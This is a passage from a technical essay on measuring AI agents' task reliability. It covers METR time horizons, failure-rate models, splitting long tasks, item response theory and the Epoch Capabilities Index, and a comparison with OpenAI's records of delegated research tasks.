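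No published time horizon can support a decision like that. An organisation can instead test the model on its own work. If the model completes 149 varied cases without a failure, the organisation can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is at least 98 percent. This is practical for short, frequent jobs such as sorting invoices, but not for projects that take a week. Published 80 percent horizons are a poor substitute even for less demanding uses, since *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that METR-style estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

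An evaluator estimating danger should look at success rates well below 50 percent. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that for some achievements, such as scientific breakthroughs, any success rate would be transformative. Low success rates also matter for an attack that somebody can attempt repeatedly. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, 59 independent attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The attacker has to survive the failures and recognise the success, so low rates are most worrying where failed attempts require few resources and go unnoticed.

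The conversion formula does not help here for the strongest models. With h at 12 hours and b at 0.6, it gives a 10 percent horizon of 467 hours, more than 15 times the length of the longest task in TH1.1. An evaluator would do better to choose a few dangerous tasks and run the model on each of them hundreds of times. If all 299 runs on a task fail, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the chance of success per attempt is below 1 percent. Repeating the same task makes sense here, unlike in the test for a 99 percent horizon, because the evaluator wants to know whether the model can ever do that task. The result applies only to the model with the tools and instructions it had in the test, and an attacker may find better ones.

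## Breaking long tasks into parts

An evaluator who can't time anyone on a 160-hour project may still be able to time people on its parts. Adding those times estimates how long the project takes, and multiplying a model's success rates on the parts estimates its chance of finishing the project. The time estimate leaves out work that belongs to no single part. Multiplying the success rates is inaccurate because a model that succeeds on one part tends to be more likely to succeed on the others.

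### Adding up human times

Suppose a project has ten parts and experts estimate 16 hours for each, or 160 hours in all.

| How the parts turn out | Real total | Real total divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Every estimate is right | 160 hours | 1 |
| Five parts take half as long as estimated, five take twice as long | 200 hours | 1.25 |
| Every part takes twice as long | 320 hours | 2 |

In the second row, every estimate is wrong by a factor of two, but the total is wrong by only a quarter. The errors only partly cancel because a part that runs over adds 16 hours, while one that finishes early saves 8. In the last row, the experts share a bias, and splitting the project into more parts would not reduce that bias.

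In work for METR, Barry found that a single estimate is usually within a factor of about four of the true time. An estimate of 160 hours therefore has an 80 percent range of roughly 42 to 610 hours. If the task is instead split into ten parts estimated at 16 hours each, with independent errors of that size, the range for the total narrows to about 160 to 430 hours, but nearly all of it lies above the experts' total of 160. This calculation assumes that a part is as likely to take double its estimate as half. If the parts are all about the same length and the estimates scatter around it, the largest overestimates outweigh the underestimates, and the experts' total is too high instead.

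Adding up measured times causes a similar problem, because METR uses geometric means, which are lower than ordinary means. Kwa wrote in his January note for METR that ordinary means would be about 25 percent higher. At that rate, ten parts whose METR-style times add up to 160 hours would take about 200 hours on average.

Somebody also has to plan the split, join the results, and redo parts when later work exposes a fault in them. If joining ten 16-hour parts takes 20 hours, two parts need redoing, and meetings take 8 hours, the total rises from 160 hours to 220. On the other hand, ten contractors who each do one part must all learn the project, while one person doing everything learns it once. If learning takes four hours, a single worker would save 36 of the hours in the sum.

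The sum of the times for the parts is a lower limit on the human time for the whole task if the people timed already know the project, because any time spent combining the parts and redoing work is extra. It is an upper limit if they are all newcomers and the parts fit together with almost no extra work. Most projects meet neither condition, so the sum could be too high or too low.

Task lengths are easiest to add up when the parts are independent, but METR doesn't count a set of independent parts as one long task. A thousand separate one-hour problems, for example, don't make a thousand-hour task. In a long debugging job, each step depends on the last, so nobody can list the parts beforehand.

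For projects in between, an evaluator can report both the total labour and the longest chain of parts that depend on one another. If four of the ten 16-hour parts can be done at the same time and the other six must follow in order, the total labour is 160 hours but the longest chain is seven parts, or 112 hours.

### Multiplying success rates

If an agent has a 99 percent chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. At 99.5 percent per step it is 61 percent, and at 99.9 percent it is 90 percent. Halving the error rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent roughly doubles the number of steps the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing, from 69 to 138.

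To use this calculation, someone has to decide what counts as a step. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided that choice by assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute of human time:

P = 2^(−t/h)

The 50 percent horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, so the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon. An hour's work then has the same chance of success whether we treat it as one task or as six ten-minute tasks that must all succeed. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

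Ord drew this curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number and METR's has two. He did not run a formal comparison. METR's published horizons allow a simple test, because if the rate is constant, the 80 percent horizon is always 0.322 times the 50 percent horizon.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon at a constant rate | 80 percent horizon from METR |
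|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | about 70 minutes |

The constant rate fits the oldest of the three tolerably and the newest badly. Some of the mismatch arises because a few failures on very short tasks flattened METR's curve. With those failures changed to successes, Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent horizon of 9 hours. A constant rate then predicts an 80 percent horizon of 2.9 hours, while the altered curve gives a little over 2 hours. Correcting for noise in the human times leaves a larger gap, between a prediction of 2 hours 27 minutes and an estimate of about 1 hour 14 minutes to 1 hour 30 minutes.

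People fit the constant rate worse still. METR's contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a 0.4 percent chance at 12 hours. The human curve was still above 20 percent there. (Ord gives 6.25 percent for 12 hours, but that is the value at six.)

Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve from survival analysis:

P = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

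This is Ord's formula when k is 1, which makes the failure rate constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first hours is less likely to fail in the next one. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, and dropped his assumption of a constant rate. He estimated k at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people.

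The table compares three curves for a model with a 12-hour horizon. Both k and the slope of METR's curve are 0.6.

| Human time | Constant rate | Weibull | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 86% | 82% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 70% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 24% | 33% |
| 160 hours | 0.01% | 4% | 17% |

For a month of work (160 hours), the predictions differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so we can't use it to test which is right at 160 hours.

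### What a falling failure rate means

Hamilton's result seems to show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. But the same curve could appear if the failure rate were constant within each task and higher for harder tasks, as Ord noted in a 2025 footnote.

Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of 16 hours. On four-hour tasks, the agent completes 6 percent of the hard ones and 84 percent of the easy ones, or 45 percent overall. If every task had the same constant failure rate, the agent's success rate on eight-hour tasks would be the square of that figure, or 20 percent. It is instead 36 percent, because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. The overall failure rate per hour therefore falls as tasks get longer, even though the rate on each task is constant.

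Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this explanation could produce any such curve whose slope (b in METR's formula, k in Hamilton's) is 1 or less. Hamilton's values below 1 therefore don't show that the failure rate falls during a task, however much data they rest on. A slope above 1 would rule out the explanation and point to a rising rate. Zhao's estimates of b exceed 1 for 15 of 32 models on TH1, but for only one of 20 on TH1.1. Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the rate changes during a task. At a constant rate, two runs of a four-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally hard eight-hour task, so the task length at which two runs both succeed half the time should be half the ordinary horizon. If the failure rate fell during a task, that length would be less than half the horizon, because the second four hours of an eight-hour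 task would be safer than a fresh four-hour run.

In METR's data it was more than half. Zhao's median estimates for the strongest models imply about 70 percent of the ordinary horizon on TH1.1 and 76 percent on TH1. None of Zhao's main analyses found clear evidence of a falling rate for any model, and several pointed to a rising one. But when the analysis was limited to the timed tasks in TH1.1, no strong model's result differed clearly from a constant rate.

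The test also assumes that the first four hours of an eight-hour task are like a four-hour task. Difficulty may instead grow faster than human time, which would produce the same numbers without any change during a run. Researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths to separate these explanations.

Differences between tasks also explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of METR's sets of runs were unanimous, when about 60 percent would be expected if the runs were independent. A technical fault shared by runs on the same day could also cause such agreement. To check for this, Zhao compared runs that METR had started close together with runs started at different times. He found no sign that runs started close together agreed more, though the check would usually miss a small effect.

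If the same factor raises or lowers a model's chance of success on every part of a project, multiplying the average success rates of the parts underestimates its chance of completing the whole project. Suppose half of all projects suit a model and half don't, and it completes 95 percent of the parts in the first group and 25 percent in the second. Its average on parts is 60 percent, so multiplication predicts an 8 percent chance of completing a five-part project. The true figure is 39 percent, because the model completes most of the projects that suit it and almost none of the others.

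### Where errors enter long runs

Multiplying the success rates of the steps also assumes that agents never repair their errors, but they repair many of them. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs by seven models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In 71 percent of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of making an error at each of 100 steps, repairing four errors in five raises its chance of finishing from 37 to 82 percent.

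The 1,184 failed runs show why errors often go unrepaired. Human annotators, working from drafts by a language model, marked the error that decided each outcome. Half of those errors had occurred by step 7, but outward signs of trouble typically appeared around step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In one run, a command to enter a project's folder failed silently, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place before an error message at step 23 revealed the problem.

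An early mistake of this kind makes later steps wrong even if the agent carries them out perfectly. It also takes more work to undo with each step that builds on it. An agent can therefore succeed much more often on a later part when it starts from a correct state than when it reaches that part in a full run.

The early errors do not clearly support a falling failure rate. Agents usually kept working after the point where the annotators saw no further recovery, which made failed runs longer, so step 7 of 27 may be well past the first quarter of the work the task required. The models were also mostly from 2025, and no combination of model and scaffold passed more than 45 percent of the tasks, so newer agents may fail later or correct more of their errors.

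Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, which they annotated using a language model. On the larger of their two datasets, errors entered a median of 18 percent of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on the contradiction in only seven of those. No response fully removed an error. That last result is weak evidence about how often agents recover, because the sample included only failed runs, and a run with a complete repair would probably have succeeded.

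### Saving progress between parts

An agent's chance of finishing a project depends heavily on how much work it loses when it fails. Suppose a project has four parts and an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing each one. It finishes 6 percent of the time if it gets one attempt at the project, and 18 percent of the time if it gets up to three attempts but must start over each time. If it can save its progress and try each part up to three times, it finishes 59 percent of the time.

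*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that works this way on computer tasks. A planning agent reads the request and the scoring code, then divides the task into milestones, such as updating a record, preparing a report and exporting it as a PDF. Each time an attempt passes a milestone's check, the system saves the workspace and the agent's notes. The resulting success rate depends on both the agent and the checks, so it would probably be lower for someone without reliable checks.

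The 59 percent also holds only if each retry is independent of earlier attempts. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have carried it into the next attempt.

Whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure matters even more when evaluators test parts of a task to rule out a dangerous ability. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four milestones where an agent has failed all ten tests at each. An evaluator wants 97.5 percent confidence that the agent's chance of completing the task is at most 1 percent. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 failures support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones by one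 method, and 185 by another. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only 10 attempts. Both results assume that the agent never does better in real use than in the tests.

### Upper and lower limits

In a single pass through a project, the chance of completing every part is at most the lowest success rate among the parts and at least 100 percent minus the sum of their failure rates. These limits hold however the parts depend on one another. The table applies them to ten equally difficult parts.

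| Success rate on each part | Lower limit | If independent | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |

The lower limit holds only if the parts cover all the work, including joining them, and the agent starts each part in the real project from a state as good as the one in the test. Early mistakes often break the second condition. The upper limit holds even when neither condition is met, but it fails if the agent can retry a part, skip it or find another route. The independent figure in the middle column is too low if shared causes of success matter most, and too high if damage from earlier parts or work missing from the list matters most, so it is not generally a limit of either kind.

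*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on them. If each part succeeds 90 percent of the time, an evaluator would learn more from a few attempts at the whole project than from a better formula. At 99 percent, the limits are close enough together to be useful, but confirming that rate takes about 300 varied tests of each part.

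## Measuring models without human times

An evaluator can measure which model is stronger, and by how much, without knowing or estimating how long the tasks take people. Item response theory is a set of statistical methods for doing this. The methods estimate the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers together, using records of who passed which tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the theory to educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams.

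### Inferring difficulty from passes and failures

A common version gives each model an ability θ, and each task a difficulty d and a slope a:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a (θ − d)))

A model has a 50 percent chance of passing a task when its ability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, d. The slope sets how quickly that chance changes as ability moves away from difficulty. The simplest version, the Rasch model, uses one slope for all tasks. If that slope is 1, the natural logarithm of a model's odds of passing is θ − d.

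Suppose an evaluator runs three models on four tasks, 100 times each, but skips two of the combinations. The table shows how often each model passed each task, along with the model abilities and task difficulties calculated from those pass rates.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 20 | 6 | not run | 0 |
| Model B | 80 | 50 | 20 | 6 | 1.39 |
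| Model C | not run | 80 | 50 | 20 | 2.77 |
| Difficulty | 0 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 4.16 | |

On task 1, A's odds of passing are 1 to 1 and B's are 4 to 1. On task 2, A's are 1 to 4 and B's are 1 to 1. B's odds are four times A's on both tasks, so B's ability is higher by ln 4, or 1.39. By the same comparison, C's ability is another 1.39 above B's. If the evaluator sets A's ability to zero, task 1 also has a difficulty of zero, because A passes it half the time. C passes task 4 with odds of 1 to 4, so the task's difficulty is 1.39 above C's ability, or 4.16.

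The scale also predicts the missing results. Model A's ability is 4.16 below the difficulty of task 4, so it has a 1.5 percent chance of passing, and model C should pass task 1 about 94 percent of the time. Real results never fit a scale this neatly, so a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded results most probable.

Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty in the table would leave all the predictions unchanged. So would doubling every number and halving the slope. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, and only differences on the same scale can be compared.

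METR's success curve has the same form as the one in item response theory, with ln t in place of the difficulty and ln h in place of the ability. METR bases difficulty on how long people take, whereas item response theory estimates it from the models' own results.

A reader of *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that the theory also quantifies how precisely an item measures ability at each level. In the formula above, this precision is a² p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. One run of a task that a model passes half the time gives about as much information as four and a half runs of a task that it passes 94 percent of the time. A model that passes every run of every task has no finite ability estimate, just as it would have an infinite time horizon. The remedy is to add a harder task, which nobody has to time people on. If a new model D nearly always passes the first three tasks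 and passes task 4 in 80 runs out of 100, its ability is 4.16 + 1.39, or 5.55, however long task 4 takes a person.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, applies this formula to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It treats each benchmark as a single item with its own difficulty and slope, and a model's score on the benchmark replaces the pass rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. In November 2026, Álvarez and Barry changed the fitting procedure to one that gives a range of plausible values for every score (*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, 2026).

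Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks. The table shows some of the data behind an older version of the index, from Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. GSM8K has school maths problems, OTIS Mock AIME has competition problems for strong secondary-school students, and FrontierMath has much harder problems, some at research level.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
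|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | | 87% | 25% |

No model in these data has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. But GPT-4 has scores on GSM8K and the Mock AIME, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have scores on the Mock AIME and FrontierMath. These overlaps place Llama 2 and GPT-5 on one scale even though they share no test.

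The connection through GPT-4 is weak. Only five models have scores on both GSM8K and the Mock AIME, and none of them got more than 7 percent on the Mock AIME. At such low scores, a few lucky answers can shift a model's estimated ability a lot, because going from 1 to 4 percent is as big a step on the ability scale as going from 50 to 80. Other benchmarks in the full index strengthen the connection, and Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment, fall between 10 and 90 percent.

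Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. How much a point changes a score depends on the benchmark. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 points should raise its score from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

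Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a gain from 140 to 150. In the formula, equal gains multiply a model's odds on any given benchmark by the same factor, so going from 50 to 80 percent and going from 80 to 94 percent are equal steps in the worked example. But this equality comes from the choice of formula. The data don't show that the two steps take the same amount of research or are equally useful.

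A single score also hides differences between kinds of work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reports an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, the order reverses, with 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable. Since METR's tasks are mostly software, a forecaster comparing the index with time horizons should probably use the software score.

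*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. It also places groups of people on each scale. By summer 2026, the strongest models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge and were reaching the level of a skilled generalist on agentic capabilities, but human experts still led on fluid intelligence. Comparisons like these relate index scores to human ability without timing anyone. However, the human groups' positions are not very certain, because four of the ten fitting runs converged on a second solution that placed them slightly differently.

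Faults in the benchmarks carry over to the index. Developers can train towards popular tests, which raises a model's score by more than its ability, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more. Developers may also report only their flattering results, so Epoch AI adds scores from its own runs and from independent leaderboards. The index is fitted to all the data at once, so new results can shift an old model's score even if nobody has tested that model again. It is therefore best to track a trend using scores that were all downloaded on the same day.

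METR's November 2026 update also includes an index called MCI. Kinniment and colleagues describe its modelling method in Appendix C, separately from their time horizon diagnostics. A forecaster using MCI scores should check which tasks they cover, how the scale is set, whether human times enter the calculation, and how many tasks the strongest models still fail. Five MCI points may not equal five ECI points, because the developers of each index choose its unit.

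An index can continue as long as some test still separates the strongest models, and adding a harder test is far cheaper than timing people on it for forty hours. But the index's unit has no meaning outside the index, so nobody can tell from a score of 166 whether a model can do a week of work.

### Whether human time tracks difficulty for AI

METR's success curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. An analyst can check this by using item response theory to estimate how hard each task is for models, then plotting that difficulty against human time. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian did this with METR's public results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1.

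They replaced METR's straight line between log human time and difficulty with a single spline for all 26 models. The spline has four interior knots and could bend anywhere but never go down. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry had fitted a separate 15-knot spline to each model, and those splines predicted unseen tasks less well than a single-slope line.

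In the fuller of their two versions, a task's difficulty combines a part from the spline, a part shared by the task's family, and a part specific to the task, so a ten-minute task can be harder for AI than its length suggests. This version also allows repeated runs of the same task to agree more often than they would by chance.

The spline is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. This may be because people spent time reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer on METR's short tasks, which added minutes to the human time without making the tasks much harder for a model.

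Time horizons are unstable where difficulty barely rises with task length. If difficulty did not rise at all between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, the slightest gain in ability would take a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Difficulty does rise a little over that range, so the jump takes some improvement. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar success rates at every task length, much more similar than those of other pairs of models whose horizons differ by as large a factor.

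To test their curves, they split METR's 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups at a time, and predicted the results on the fifth. They scored the predictions in four ways and weighted the tasks in three, and both spline versions beat the single-slope line on all 12 combinations. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new 50 percent estimates fall outside METR's 95 percent intervals. For the strongest models, however, the spline and the single-slope line nearly coincide, so the new curves hardly change the estimates for models released in 2026.

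Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the models' abilities without converting them into time. They chose the zero and the unit that brought the abilities as close as possible to METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. The match was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.996, and visibly closer than the match between METR's horizons and Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons. They suggest that METR's method may have been estimating this unitless ability. A model's ability depends on its results on every task, so one flat stretch in the middle barely affects it.

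That finding supports the shape of METR's trend more than the specific hours on its axis. A forecaster can read METR's graph as a record of rising ability on the suite, even in the range where the time horizons are inaccurate. But both sets of numbers come from the same passes and failures, so their agreement is not evidence that the suite represents software work in general.

### Two tests for a new suite

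Nguyen and Fithian propose two tests for anyone who builds a time horizon on longer tasks or in another field.

Predictiveness is how well human time predicts AI success. Suppose one model has a horizon of 4 minutes and another has a horizon of 15. If the second model does hardly any better than the first on tasks of either length, its longer horizon reflects very little extra ability. To check for this, the analyst plots each task's difficulty against its log human time and compares the fitted curve with a reference line. The line has the slope at which human time would explain half of the variation in difficulty. METR's suite does well overall, but between 2 and 30 minutes its curve is much flatter than the reference line.

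The other test is comparability, which is whether equal multiples of human time correspond to equal gains. A suite can be strongly predictive overall and still fail this test if difficulty rises faster in one range of human times than in another. On METR's graph, a tenfold increase in human time has the same height everywhere on the axis, even across the flat stretch, where a model needs much less improvement to achieve it.

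For both tests, Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work, that a single number can describe a model's ability, and that human times are accurate and mean the same thing for every task. The last assumption is weakest for tasks around the length of the strongest models' horizons, because most of the longest tasks in TH1.1 have only estimated times. If researchers guess longer times for tasks that look hard, their estimates could match the tasks' difficulty for AI more closely than real timings would.

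They also warn that nobody has reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks longer than 30 hours. Difficulty might level off after a day, perhaps because a month of work mostly repeats the same kinds of step as a day of work. A small gain in ability would then extend a model's horizon from a day to a month. Or difficulty might rise more steeply, perhaps because agents lose track of long plans, and even large gains would barely extend the horizon. A straight-line fit would look normal in both cases. The two tests could reveal the bend, but only if somebody had timed people on the longer tasks. TH2 includes such tasks, but their lengths are estimated.

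### Where human time predicts poorly

Human time predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks, but it has predicted it poorly in several other areas. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's July 2025 cross-domain study, in which Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. Kwa and Cheng questioned whether a time horizon was a sound measure for those tasks.

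A model's horizon can be short even when human time predicts its success well. The same study found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceive images poorly, according to Kwa's January note for METR. Human time could still predict success on such tasks, which would make the horizon low but meaningful. On video tasks where human time correlates only weakly with success, even a correctly calculated horizon is of little use for predicting which tasks a model can do.

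SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, is a more surprising case because most of METR's tasks are also software tasks. OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model completed it. Kwa thinks pay should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours and writes that he still doesn't know why there is no correlation. But clients may also pay more for urgent or tedious work, so the result is weaker evidence against human time as a predictor of model success than it would be if someone had timed the jobs.

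The broadest challenge comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary study based on thousands of workers' evaluations of labour-market tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that it found that human time poorly predicts AI success across a wide range of economically relevant tasks. If that holds up, a forecaster can't use a horizon measured on software to predict which office tasks a model will be able to do.

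Some of the difference between studies may come from their different ranges of task length. METR's original suite ran from one second to 30 hours, nearly 17 doublings, and human time explained about 80 percent of the variation in success. Suppose another study had the same amount of variation around the trend but used tasks from 15 minutes to 4 hours, a range of four doublings. If both sets of tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, human time would explain only about 19 percent of the variation in the narrower study. An analyst should therefore compare the ranges before concluding that human time matters less in one field than in another. METR's high figure also depends on including very short tasks, and human time is a much poorer guide to which of two tasks of similar length a model will complete.

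Item response theory can still be useful when task difficulty correlates only weakly with human time. The same tasks may be hard for different models, even if the tasks' lengths don't explain why. An index would then work as well as before, but nobody could convert it into hours. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that in robotics, for example, some property other than human time may be a better measure of progress.

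### Converting an index back into hours

Where human time predicts difficulty, an evaluator can express an ability index in units of human time, a method Nguyen and Fithian call capability anchoring. The evaluator estimates abilities and difficulties from the models' results, fits a curve relating difficulty to human time on tasks with known times, and uses the curve to find the human time at which a model has a 50% chance of success.

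In the worked example, suppose task 1 takes people 15 minutes, task 2 takes an hour and task 3 takes four hours, while nobody has timed task 4. Each fourfold increase in time adds 1.39 to the difficulty, so

human time = 15 minutes × exp(d)

Substituting a model's ability for d gives its horizon, which is 15 minutes for A, one hour for B and four hours for C. Model D, with an ability of 5.55, gets a horizon of 64 hours, 16 times the length of the longest timed task. D's results on task 4 do show that it is stronger than C, but the 64-hour figure is based on the assumption that difficulty keeps growing at the same rate above four hours. The table shows the results if difficulty grows at half or twice that rate.

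| Difficulty added by each fourfold increase in time above four hours | Human time of task 4 | Horizon of model D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 64 hours | 1,024 hours |
| 1.39 | 16 hours | 64 hours |
| 2.77 | 8 hours | 16 hours |

All three rows fit every pass, failure and human timing in the example equally well. More runs or more models would make the estimate of D's ability more precise but wouldn't help us choose between the rows.

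*BRIDGE* (2026) uses the conversion in the opposite direction, to predict how long untimed tasks take people. It infers each task's difficulty from many models' passes and failures on several benchmarks, calibrates difficulty against known human times, and then predicts the missing times. This could save a lot of money on tasks of ordinary length. For a task harder than all the timed ones, the prediction again relies on extending the line beyond the data. If an evaluator used these predictions to calculate a time horizon, models would be judged against task lengths inferred from models' own results, so a close fit between human time and success would no longer be evidence that the two are related.

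The same limits apply to published indices. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's 16-point lead over GPT-5 equals 3.2 doublings, or a horizon 9.2 times as long. The table applies this rate and others to METR's two estimates for GPT-5.

| Points per doubling | GPT-5's horizon | Converted horizon for GPT-6 Astra |
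|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 h 17 min (TH1) | 21 hours |
| 5 | 3 h 34 min (TH1.1) | 33 hours |
| 4 | 3 h 34 min (TH1.1) | 57 hours |
| 6 | 3 h 34 min (TH1.1) | 23 hours |

Every figure in the last column is above the 16 hours at which METR stops trusting measurements on TH1.1, and two exceed the length of the longest task in that suite. The estimates also depend on whether we use overall or software scores. If we start from 3 hours 34 minutes, allow 5 points per doubling, and assume that GPT-5 scores 150 on both, Fable 5.1 would have a horizon of 25 hours by its overall score and 38 hours by its software score.

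The rate of 5 points per doubling also comes from models that METR had already measured when the index started. Adding newer models would help only if their horizons were reliable, and the strongest ones are too close to the top of the suite for that. A forecaster can calculate Astra's converted horizon to the minute, but the calculation uses no new human timings. To improve it, somebody would have to time people on the harder tasks that separate the newest models. In the worked example, timing people on task 4 would be enough to show whether it takes 8 hours or 64, and so whether model D's horizon is 16 hours or 1,024.

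## Comparing test results with real work

A forecaster can check a model's success curve against records of tasks that people actually gave to AI agents. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 predicts success on about 70 percent of tasks that take people two to four hours, and on 61 percent of tasks that take four to eight hours. If a company's records show much lower success rates for newer models, then either the curve doesn't describe that company's work or the records measure something different. In 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures that allow this comparison.

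### OpenAI's records of delegated tasks

*Research acceleration* (September 2026) was OpenAI's first analysis of how its researchers use coding agents, and it tracked success rates from January to July. OpenAI grouped the researchers' requests by the estimated time a person would need, then used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts sessions into categories, to determine whether each task had succeeded. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. "Researcher" includes anyone in the research organisation, such as people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

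OpenAI published a follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November, and had updated its method by then. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two columns show what METR's curves predict for the middle of each band.

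| Estimated human time | OpenAI, March | OpenAI, October | METR's curve for GPT-5 (TH1) | METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 46% | 70% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 32% | 61% |

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents did about as well on delegated work as GPT-5 had on METR's tasks of the same nominal length. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI's researchers presumably had much stronger models by October 2026. Measured this way, success on real work was more than a year behind success on METR's tests.

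Applying METR's formula to the two success rates for each month gives a rough time horizon for OpenAI's real work. The 50 percent horizon rose from 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling about every five months, compared with a little over four months on TH1.1. The records suggest a much shorter horizon than METR's tests do, but a fairly similar rate of growth.

On the same calculation, the 80 percent horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16, which would imply a doubling time of about 19 months. But both success rates used in the calculation are for tasks longer than two hours, so the 80 percent figures are extrapolations to much shorter tasks. The odds of success also rose more on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones. This flattens the fitted curve and holds down the estimated 80 percent horizon, even if agents became much more reliable on short tasks.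 Success rates on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes would show how much the 80 percent horizon actually rose.

### How delegation and scoring affect the rates

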